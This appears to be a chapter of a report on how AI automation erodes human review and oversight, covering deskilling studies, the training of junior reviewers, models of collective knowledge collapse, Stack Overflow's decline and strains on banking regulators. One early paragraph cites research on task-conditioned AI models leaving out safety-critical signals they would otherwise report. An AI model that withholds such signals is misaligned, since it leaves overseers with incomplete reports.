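There is a serious case for replacing human checkers altogether. An AI checker can read every file without getting tired or facing pressure from a manager. Its owner can test it on thousands of known errors before relying on it, which few firms do with their staff. If it catches 60 of every 100 errors, human reviewers who catch 24 percent of the other 40 add fewer than 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3 percent of healthy women, slightly below the reader's 95.2 percent.

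But when the same researchers ran the system alongside normal care at 12 sites, the incoming data differed enough from the test data that the threshold for flagging a case needed recalibration. Somebody has to notice such a change, which is fairly easy in breast screening because most missed cancers show up within a few years and hospitals record them. A lender has to wait longer for bad loans to default, and it never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it may have no good way to tell whether its checker still works.

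An AI checker may also miss problems outside its instructions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a specific task, omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. A person told to verify an applicant's income might still mention that the signature looks forged. The checker may also miss the same problems as the model it checks, in which case its catch rate on known errors will overstate how much it adds.

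Even an excellent AI checker mainly helps people look for problems and recognize them. Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides would have gained little from better alerts, and Robodebt's targets would have rewarded staff for clearing alerts quickly. A lender with an AI checker still needs people who have the authority to stop a loan and understand lending well enough to recognize when the checker is wrong. Four people might be enough where there used to be forty, but they would still need somewhere to learn the work.

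## How automation reduces the supply of people able to review

Mortgage reviewers learn mostly by working through thousands of ordinary files with someone more experienced nearby. Once software takes over those files, experienced reviewers may get worse for lack of practice, and newcomers may never become good.

These losses differ in timing. A reviewer who is out of practice may get worse within months and can probably recover as quickly. The effects of hiring fewer juniors take much longer to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior reviewers. Each year 50 retire, and 50 people who joined as juniors eight years earlier replace them. If firms halve their junior hiring today, the number of seniors stays the same for eight years. It then falls by 25 a year, to 750 after another ten years. If firms then notice the shortage and return to hiring at the old rate, the first of the additional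 juniors become senior eight years later, when only 550 seniors are left. The banking regulator, which recruits from the same trade, would face the same delay.

Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to verify work by first doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the number of future verifiers just as verification skills become more valuable. They call this the "missing junior loop".

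### Experts who stop practicing

The best-known evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence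 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. The fall was also largest in the clinics that started with the highest detection rates, as you would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

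A further reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with AI switched on, which is also below the original 28.4 percent, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

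Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They found no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas (the Polish study) or polyps of at least 5 millimeters (the Norwegian study), so its figures can be compared only within a row.

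| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be better news for the doctors than for oversight, because people who review automated decisions work with the automation all the time. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and their group was gaining ordinary experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden a decline. Sánchez's broader review of AI in diagnosis found direct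 evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Reviewing a loan file has more in common with those tasks than with flying by hand. The study was small and could not show how good the pilots had been before they relied on automation.

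An employer has some reason to prevent this kind of loss, because it suffers when its own experts get worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations using AI agents rotate the people who oversee them and set up procedures that preserve their skills. A firm can do both without anyone else's cooperation, but training newcomers is harder for it to justify.

### Who pays for a beginner

Most of what a junior reviewer learns is useful to any lender. Beginners can pay for this training by accepting low wages, but only while their routine work is worth something to their employer.

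Suppose a junior does $45,000 worth of routine work a year and takes up $15,000 worth of a senior reviewer's time. The lender can pay a wage of up to $30,000 without losing money. Then software becomes available that does the same work for $5,000 a year. The junior now saves the lender only $5,000 and still takes up $15,000 worth of senior time, so the lender breaks even only if the junior pays it $10,000 a year.

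The training may still be well worth having. If one year of it makes the junior $20,000 a year more productive for 30 years, the gain is $600,000 before discounting. But few beginners can afford to pay for a job, and banks are reluctant to lend against a skill they can't repossess. If the lender employing the junior bears the cost itself, a rival can hire the trained reviewer away and gain whatever the reviewer is worth to it beyond the wage it pays. Outsiders also gain if the reviewer goes on to catch errors that would have hurt them. The lender has no reason to count either benefit, so the loss of training is an externality.

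### Learning from the best experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models this problem in a whole economy. Everyone spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Novices start out identical and have no savings. Experts differ in skill, and their skill is tacit, meaning they cannot fully explain it in words. A novice can acquire it only by working beside an expert, and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert.

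Each expert's project requires N units of routine work. Machines do I of those units better than novices can, so the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. By assumption, N − I is greater than one. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the most skilled 1/(N − I) of experts can hire. The economy grows because each of these experts passes on their skill to more than one novice, while the less skilled experts teach nobody. Output is multiplied by (N − I)^θ each generation, where θ is larger when there are more exceptional experts to learn from.

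Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5, and with machines that are twice as productive as novices. Each hiring expert then takes on 1.7 novices, and the top 59 percent of experts do all the teaching. If machines become able to do another half unit of routine work, each hiring expert needs only 1.2 novices, so the top 83 percent of experts teach. Every novice still has a job, but 29 percent of them now learn from experts who were not good enough to hire anyone before.

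With these values, output immediately rises by 68 percent, because machines do the work better and more experts can run projects. But growth falls from 30 to 10 percent per generation. Three generations later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and the gap keeps widening. The values are illustrative, so the useful result is the pattern of an early gain followed by a growing loss.

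The market does not correct this because wages in the model cannot fall below zero, where a zero wage represents very low pay or very long hours. Novices compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower pay. Once pay reaches zero, they cannot offer to work for less, even though the training is worth more to them than the machine is to the expert. If novices could borrow against their future earnings, they could pay to keep these positions. Without that option, the best experts automate too much. If people care enough about the future, people as a whole are worse off than if nobody had adopted the new machines.

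A 2025 version of the paper estimated that automating entry-level work with AI could lower annual growth in the United States by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on how much work firms automate. That version used a different model, in which novices could not tell good experts from bad ones, so the estimate is not a result of the current model.

Ide also shows that the conclusion can reverse if machines save experts so much supervision time that they run more projects and hire more novices in total. That is unlikely if the machines are only slightly better than novices, or if experts spend most of their time supervising the work that novices still do. New kinds of work for novices also speed up learning, and automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does no harm. A lender probably loses no future reviewers by automating the retyping of payslip figures, but it is more likely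 to lose some if it automates the judgment of whether a payslip looks genuine.

The model relies on strong assumptions, especially that workers pass on their skills perfectly and that there are always a few experts far better than the rest. It also measures output and does not directly measure how well people catch errors. But independent evidence suggests that whom people learn from matters. Ide cites a study of a large American company in which young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Another study found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards.

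### When no firm can change how much people learn

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes a problem that would remain even if beginners could borrow. In its model, people learn by doing tasks, and learn faster when firms automate fewer of them. Once they are skilled enough, they become managers, who use the same technology to create new tasks for beginners. AI can therefore remove some opportunities to learn and create others.

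In the model, skills are useful throughout an industry, and each firm is a small part of it. Firms therefore ignore how their automation, or their creation of new tasks, affects what the industry's workers learn. Workers cannot solve the problem by accepting lower pay, because one worker's pay cut is too small to change how a firm organizes its work. The effect is a pecuniary externality because it works through wages and careers, but it still causes real harm.

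If learning matters enough, the same technology can lead to either of two stable outcomes. In one, firms automate little, people learn a lot, and skilled managers keep creating new work. In the other, firms automate most or all of the work and people learn little or nothing. Cheaper technology makes the first outcome better and the second worse. New workers can expect to be better off overall in the high-learning economy, but they earn less there while they are still doing routine tasks, so a young person who compares only starting wages would prefer the low-learning one. Firms also gain little from moving to the high-learning outcome, because their profits are about the same in both.

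Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage the creation of new tasks. These results are theoretical, and the double outcome appears only when workers have the potential to learn a lot on the job.

Garicano and Rayo are less pessimistic. In their 2025 model, as Afrouzi and colleagues describe it, an expert and a novice go ahead with training whenever their joint gain is large enough. AI reduces the value of the novice's routine work but can make a fully trained expert more valuable, so apprenticeships may survive. The disagreement is largely about whether the people who gain from training can pay for it. A large lender that keeps its staff for decades may come close to Garicano and Rayo's case, while an industry of small lenders with high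 staff turnover looks more like Afrouzi and colleagues' case.

### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues add a second threat to the supply of expertise, which they call the "codifier's curse". Experts turn what they know into data, and firms use the data to train the software that replaces them. Suppose a lender pays its best reviewer a bonus to go through 20,000 old files and explain each decision. The lender gets a better model, which makes other reviewers' skills worth less and gives beginners less reason to learn the trade. Experts as a group can end up worse off even if each one acts sensibly. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to end up with people setting the goals, machines doing the work, and a shrinking group of overstretched people answering for the results.

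This argument is in some tension with Ide's. Ide's model depends on expertise that people cannot write down, while the codifier's curse depends on experts recording enough of it to train a machine. If they can, software may also learn to review, and a shortage of reviewers matters less. If they can't, the shortage matters more, but experts have less to fear from explaining their decisions. How much experts can record probably varies by task. A reviewer can easily explain why an income figure is implausible, but may struggle to say what made a signature look wrong.

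Recording expertise would also produce explanations of 20,000 decisions, which would be excellent teaching material if the lender let people learn from them.

### What is happening to young workers' jobs

If firms are cutting the routine work that beginners learn from, hiring of young people should fall first in the jobs most exposed to AI. Some evidence fits this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Ide cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount.

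Other studies find smaller effects. According to press reports in November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Of the studies Ide reviews, one from Denmark found that workers had widely adopted chatbots with little measurable effect on earnings, and one from Brazil found that AI displaced young workers in administrative jobs but helped them in production jobs.

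The missing junior loop predicts that junior hiring will fall while senior employment holds steady. The same pattern can appear in an ordinary slowdown, when firms stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Job counts are also a poor measure of learning. A junior who keeps the job but lets software read the files may learn very little, while one who loses a place at a leading firm may or may not learn just as much at a smaller one. Ide notes that existing studies do not follow displaced juniors to their next jobs, and that the evidence of graduates moving to smaller firms is so far anecdotal.

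### Simulated practice and AI tutors

Routine work may be a slow way to learn. Catalini and colleagues expect AI-driven "synthetic practice" to shorten the time it takes to master a skill, and Ide accepts that AI could help novices learn by giving them many examples and guidance on demand.

In lending, there is a good case for training juniors on old files with known outcomes. If a lender's model gets 50 of every 1,000 files wrong, a junior who reads 1,000 files sees 50 errors and may wait years to find out which loans failed. A training program could put an error in one file out of four and reveal the answer at once, so the junior would see 250 errors in the same number of files.

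Simulation could also make training cheaper, though it would not make beginners' routine work valuable again. In the earlier example, if simulation cut the cost of the senior time each junior needs from $15,000 to $2,000, the lender could afford to pay the junior at most $3,000 a year. Training might then move to schools that charge fees, which would favor people who can pay or borrow.

So far, the evidence that people learn from working with AI is weak. Pedersen and colleagues expected the Norwegian doctors to keep finding more polyps after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors improved while the AI was on, but almost none of that gain remained after it was removed, when the analysis accounted for differences between the doctors. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin that randomly assigned workers to use AI and found that it reduced the skills they picked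 up. Neither result rules out a tutor designed for teaching. The colonoscopy software marked suspicious spots as the doctor looked, whereas a tutor could make learners commit to an answer before showing them what they missed.

A simulator's usefulness also depends on the cases it contains. Flight simulators work well partly because engineers know how an aircraft behaves when an engine fails. But mortgage fraud changes as people find new ways to deceive lenders, and a library of old files doesn't include the new methods. Somebody has to recognize them in live applications and add them to the library. If every lender has stopped reading ordinary files, nobody may be left to do that.

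## How reliance on AI can run down common knowledge

When a reviewer works out that an applicant's payslip is forged, the lender avoids a bad loan. The reviewer also learns something about forgeries in general, which other lenders can use once they hear about it. Acemoglu and colleagues built their February 2026 model around this by-product. If AI tells people what they need to know about a particular case, they have less reason to work it out themselves, and everyone else loses the general knowledge that work would have produced.

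### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how mortgage fraud works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as whether this applicant earns the income stated on the form. Each person guesses two hidden numbers, one that is the same for everybody and one that is specific to that person's case. A guess counts as right if it is within one unit of the true number.

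How often a guess is right depends on its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. A guess with precision x is right with probability P(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A precision of 1 gives a 68 percent chance of being right, and a precision of 4 gives 95 percent. A person's expected payoff is

U = A·P(X) + B·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α

where X is the precision of general knowledge, Y is the precision of what the person knows about the case, and e is effort. A is the value of getting the general part right, B is the extra value of getting both parts right, and the two add up to 1. The last term is the cost of effort, which rises faster than effort itself because α is greater than 1. Being right only about the case earns nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but does not understand the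 disease.

Knowledge of the case is Y = s + ke + m. Here s is what the person knows at the start, k is how much each unit of effort adds, and m is the accuracy of the AI's advice about the case. People increase their effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

B·P(X)·k·p(Y) = e^(α−1)

where p(Y) is how fast the chance of being right rises with precision. It shrinks as Y grows, so better AI advice reduces effort. Better general knowledge increases effort, because facts about a case are worth more to someone who can interpret them. The equation leaves out the person's own contribution to general knowledge, which is too small to affect that person's payoff. Added together, these contributions are what sustains the common stock, so they are an externality.

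### How the stock of knowledge changes

General knowledge then changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

X(t) is the stock of general knowledge in period t, E(t) is the total effort of everyone who shares knowledge, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock. Σ² measures how much the world changes each period, for example because fraudsters adopt new methods. Effort adds λE to the stock, then change makes part of it out of date. Even with unlimited effort, X cannot exceed 1/Σ².

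Suppose Σ² is 0.1, and AI lowers λE from 1 to either 0.5 or 0.1, where it stays.

| Knowledge added each period (λE) | Long-run stock (X) | Chance of being right about the general part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Halving the flow of new knowledge lowers the chance of being right by only 6 percentage points, and even after a cut of nine-tenths, people are still right two-thirds of the time. The decline is also gradual. If λE drops from 1 to 0.1, the chance of being right is still 0.86 after one period and 0.76 after five. Any steady flow of effort, however small, keeps the stock of knowledge above zero, so it can run out only if effort keeps falling as knowledge declines.

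### When the decline feeds on itself

In the full model, people put in less effort as knowledge falls, because those who understand less gain less from studying a case. How sharply effort falls matters, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 percent.

When the stock of common knowledge (X) is already small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity (ε) of 2, people cut their effort to half, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, which is a very strong response because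 halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth.

Below the line, the stock of general knowledge settles at a single positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but there is no tipping point. Above the line, two stable outcomes are possible, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none.

In a simplified version of the model, Σ² stays at 0.1, the elasticity is 8, and λE = 2.33 × P(X)^8. If the stock of knowledge starts high, it settles at 2.70, but if it ever drops below a tipping point of about 1.0, it declines to zero. AI that reduces effort by 10 percent at every level of knowledge lowers the level at which the stock settles to 2.33 and raises the tipping point to 1.2. If AI reduces effort by 20 percent, the stock declines to zero from any starting point. Because the elasticity is so high, AI would cut effort by 20 percent if it lowered the reward for effort by less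 than 3 percent. The decline would be slow, however, taking more than a hundred periods to bring the stock from 2.70 to 1.

### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

AI can become too accurate for people's long-run good even if knowledge never collapses. The next table takes the three levels of λE from the earlier example and adds invented figures for how often people, with whatever AI help they have, are right about their own case.

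| AI advice | Right about the case | λE | Right about both at first | Right about both in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Moderately accurate | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Very accurate | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The very accurate AI produces the best decisions at first, but the moderately accurate one does better in the long run. Both are better than no AI. If accuracy keeps rising, however, people in the model eventually do worse than with no AI, and their payoff falls toward zero. This happens because improving advice that is already good helps little, while losing more general knowledge hurts a lot when it is already scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak as AI accuracy rises, provided people know a minimum about their case before they start. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice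 lowers long-run welfare.

In the model, sharing knowledge more widely always helps, but the benefit grows slowly. With an elasticity of 5, a community ten times larger can eventually tolerate AI advice whose precision is only about 0.9 higher before knowledge collapses.

### What the result depends on

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that knowing about a case is useless without general knowledge. A homebuyer who follows correct advice to choose a fixed-rate loan benefits without understanding mortgages. If AI recommends the whole decision and is nearly always right, people may not need much general knowledge to do well. The assumption is more realistic for reviewers, because they have to recognize when the advice is wrong.

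Collapse also becomes less likely if people can learn about a case without learning much in general, or the reverse. In one such version that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, general learning rises only with the square root of effort, and the elasticity must exceed 8 before knowledge can collapse.

Nobody has measured that elasticity, and Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors and lawyers keep learning partly because of licensing, liability and reputation, but effort to learn may fall sharply where nobody monitors it. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting what each team contributes publicly, such as documentation and shared solutions. This would mainly measure the short-run response, while the collapse of common knowledge depends on the long-run response.

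They also object that the model holds the categories of knowledge fixed, so it leaves out new skills that AI might create, such as judging machine output. They add that people have predicted mental decline from new technologies since Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. That record is a reason to be cautious about such predictions, but it is weak evidence about this one, because writing stored people's reasoning, while AI can replace it.

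Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model belongs to one short-lived generation and makes an effort only for private gain. Real communities include older experts whose main work is to teach and preserve knowledge, much as grandmothers help raise children who are not their own. AI advice does not remove their reason for doing this work. If they add some knowledge every period, the common stock cannot fall to zero.

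Robbins is right about the mathematics, but a stock of knowledge above zero may still be low. If these experts add 0.01 per period in the earlier example and nobody else adds anything, people are eventually right about the general part only 42 percent of the time. Older experts were once beginners too, so they are a lasting solution only if somebody keeps training new ones.

### When AI produces general knowledge itself

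In the basic model, AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. This assumption was already doubtful when the paper appeared, and results from later in 2026 make it untenable for mathematics. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts written by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. In November, the company released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size, Andreas Maier reported. Mathematicians had worked on that question for decades.

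In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues account for AI-generated knowledge by adding a machine contribution to λE. In the earlier example, a machine contribution of 0.1 with no human effort would keep the stock at 0.95. A contribution of 5 would raise it to 5, and people would then be right about the general part 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when they relied on their own work. In this extension, more accurate advice about cases still lowers the stock for any given machine contribution. But progress in AI is likely to increase both the accuracy of advice and the machine contribution, so general knowledge could grow overall.

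AI can also help people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, which would raise λ even if the doctor put in less effort.

These gains may come more slowly in lending than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof at once, and the Xena Project found that about 45 percent of OpenAI's October papers came with checkable proof code. But a claim that a pattern of bank deposits indicates fraud may take years to confirm. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise expect AI-generated data to add most where software can verify the result.

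Kallel and El Louadi also predict that AI's advice will eventually get worse as people add less to the knowledge it draws on. They regard this as the most distinctive test of their theory, but it tests an addition to the theory, because the AI's accuracy about cases is fixed in the basic model. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models this kind of feedback and finds that it partly corrects itself, because AI displaces fewer workers once its data get worse.

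### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, fits the model closely. People come to fix their own code and leave behind an answer that others can use. The number of new questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The site received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, less than 1 percent of the monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014.

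By 2022 the yearly number was 39 percent below its 2016 level. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November, so it cannot explain that part of the decline. Programmers had long complained of hostile moderation, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent met obstacles such as being closed or getting no response. In a 2024 study cited by Kallel and El Louadi, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues isolated the effect of ChatGPT better by comparing Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in six months relative to the comparison groups.

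The questions that disappeared were mostly easy ones on common topics. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. After three years, the number of questions was about 80 percent below its earlier trend, with the largest drop in the most popular languages. They also used an AI model to grade a sample of questions about Python, a widely used language. Basic questions fell from about 33 to 7 percent of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent.

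The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If Python questions also fell by 80 percent, then for every 100 asked before, 20 were asked afterward, and the number of advanced ones fell from 15 to about 11. That is a much smaller decline than in the total. The site probably already had answers to many of the missing easy questions, so the drop in questions overstates the loss of knowledge.

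Some of the knowledge may also have moved elsewhere. When a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, the solution may survive in a private chat or a company's internal notes. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the Stack Overflow figures cannot distinguish this from a real loss. Moving knowledge out of public view does some of the same damage to oversight as losing it, because regulators and rival firms cannot learn from records they cannot see. PPC Land notes that the latest entries in the remaining archive increasingly describe older tools.

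### Why Wikipedia looks different

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker, especially about its editors. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write versions of popular, recently created articles. They compared articles that closely matched the AI's version with those that did not, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

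Among articles up to six months old, those that matched the AI's version received about 29,000 fewer views a month relative to the others. They also received about 7 fewer edits, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the gap opened because views and edits of the other articles rose, while activity on the matching articles did not fall much.

Studies of Wikipedia as a whole have found little lasting change among editors. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of the English edition, found an immediate drop in activity when ChatGPT appeared, but no long-term change in the trend for discussion and coordination beyond what changes in article editing would predict. Readership may be changing more. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports slightly fewer views in some scientific categories in late 2024 but does not establish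 that AI caused this. PPC Land cites an 8 percent fall in human traffic over a year.

People's reasons for contributing may explain the difference between the two sites. Someone who posts on Stack Overflow usually wants help with a problem, and a chatbot can now provide it. A Wikipedia editor rarely needs the article, so AI takes away less of the reason to write it. In that respect, editors are like Robbins's older experts. Mortgage reviewers are more like programmers with a bug to fix, since they gain general knowledge from work they do for another purpose. But Lyu and colleagues warn that editors may respond to AI more slowly than readers, some of whom would have become editors.

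### Limiting AI's accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could protect learning by adding random noise to AI's advice about individual cases. If the advice has a precision of 4 and is right 95 percent of the time on its own, noise with a variance of 0.75 would reduce its precision to 1 and its accuracy to 68 percent.

If knowledge has already fallen too far, the researchers recommend suppressing AI advice entirely until the stock of knowledge recovers, then permanently capping the advice's accuracy at the best long-run level. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research for a general audience, calls the first phase a temporary moratorium. The plan works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI, because below that point even a permanent ban would not bring knowledge back.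 In the example with an elasticity of 8, the tipping point is about 1.0.

The losses from a moratorium could be large. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during any finite transition don't affect their assessment. But those losses would matter to people living through the moratorium, especially patients whose doctors had lost access to good advice.

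A cap without a moratorium would also make decisions worse at first. If a regulator limited the very accurate AI from the earlier table to the accuracy of the moderately accurate one while general knowledge was still at 2.70, people would make worse decisions for about ten periods than they would without the cap. Later gains would not make up for those losses until around period 35, even if people cared about the distant future as much as the present. This calculation also leaves out the effort that the more accurate AI would have saved them.

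Enforcement would also be difficult. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that a country acting alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage. They think limits are more realistic in professions where rules already govern how people give advice. *Generative AI and Data Quality* instead proposes taxing AI when many firms compete, to make them pay for the damage that AI-generated material does to future data. It recommends a subsidy if a few firms dominate, because those firms already hold back too much.

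Pooling what people learn is safer, since it raises welfare in the model at every level of AI accuracy. The method of pooling matters, though. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialized local systems with one global AI system can make learning worse. For mortgage fraud, a banking regulator could collect the forgeries that lenders discover and share them with every lender's reviewers, without making anyone's software less accurate.

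## How automation in an industry weakens its regulators

A banking regulator that collects forgeries from lenders and passes them on needs staff who know enough about mortgage fraud to see which cases matter. Many of them learned this by working at a lender. Regulators also depend on the firms they oversee for explanations and records, and sometimes to do the checking. A lender that replaces its forty reviewers with a scoring model may therefore make the regulator's work harder without breaking any rule. If automation were damaging these dependencies, each would show different signs, but regulators have so far published little that would reveal them.

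### Recruits

When a lender dismisses its reviewers, the regulator benefits at first, because it can choose among forty experienced people who are looking for work. Years later, it would struggle to recruit. In the earlier example of an industry that halves its junior hiring, the number of senior reviewers falls from 1,000 to 750 within eighteen years. A regulator that needs five recruits a year can still find them, but it has to compete with lenders for them. Lenders can respond to a shortage by paying more, but many regulators pay on government scales that they can't raise at will, so they would have to hire less experienced people or leave posts empty.

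If this were happening, new examiners would have fewer years of industry experience and vacancies would take longer to fill. Both changes would appear several years after automation, first at agencies that regulate industries that automated early. Regulators could check for them in their personnel files.

The published figures mostly concern a different shortage, that of AI skills. National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* reports a survey in which 47 percent of regulators and 41 percent of financial institutions named a lack of AI and machine learning talent as a key issue. Because the difference is so small, a general shortage of these skills is a likelier explanation than automation draining them from regulators in particular. The survey figures also don't measure whether examiners still understand loans.

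### Explanations

An examiner who doubts a loan can ask the reviewer who approved it. If a model approved the loan, the examiner has to ask the people who run the model, who may know how well it performs on average but not why it approved this applicant. If the lender bought the model, those people may have to ask the supplier. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63 percent of surveyed financial firms used internal AI workflows built on outside companies' foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that authorities said they had difficulty monitoring suppliers that fall outside financial regulation.

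After a lender automates, it will probably take longer to answer examiners' questions, refer more of them to a supplier, and leave more without a useful answer. A regulator could test this by comparing similar lenders that automated in different years, using correspondence it already holds.

In the Cambridge survey, 60 percent of traditional financial institutions named the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a leading risk, compared with 42 percent of regulators. Opinions are weak evidence, but firms are in a better position than regulators to notice what their own staff no longer know.

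A regulator can limit the damage by requiring each firm to keep people who understand its models. In a summary published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, World Bank staff report that authorities in emerging economies consider it essential for firms to understand their own AI applications. A handful of people at each firm might be enough, if they knew lending as well as software.

### Reasons on file

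A reviewer who approves a loan usually leaves a note, such as "second job confirmed with employer by phone". An examiner can check the note against the documents and can often identify a poor decision from the reason given. A scoring model produces a number instead, perhaps with a list of the factors that counted most. Complex models may predict defaults better, but their many interacting variables make it hard to tell which inputs produced a given score.

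Regulators are wary of using AI in their own work. No more than 15 percent of the authorities in the Cambridge survey were piloting or using AI for any single licensing task. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests one reason may be that regulators have to explain clearly why they refused a license.

Written reasons can mislead as well. A reviewer who disliked an applicant may write down a more respectable reason, and a rushed reviewer may copy the note from the last file. Replacing notes with scores weakens supervision only if the notes were informative. A regulator could test this by giving examiners a set of past decisions that include known errors, half with reviewers' notes and half with model scores and the main factors behind them. If examiners caught as many errors with the scores as with the notes, the change would not have weakened supervision.

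### The time between examinations

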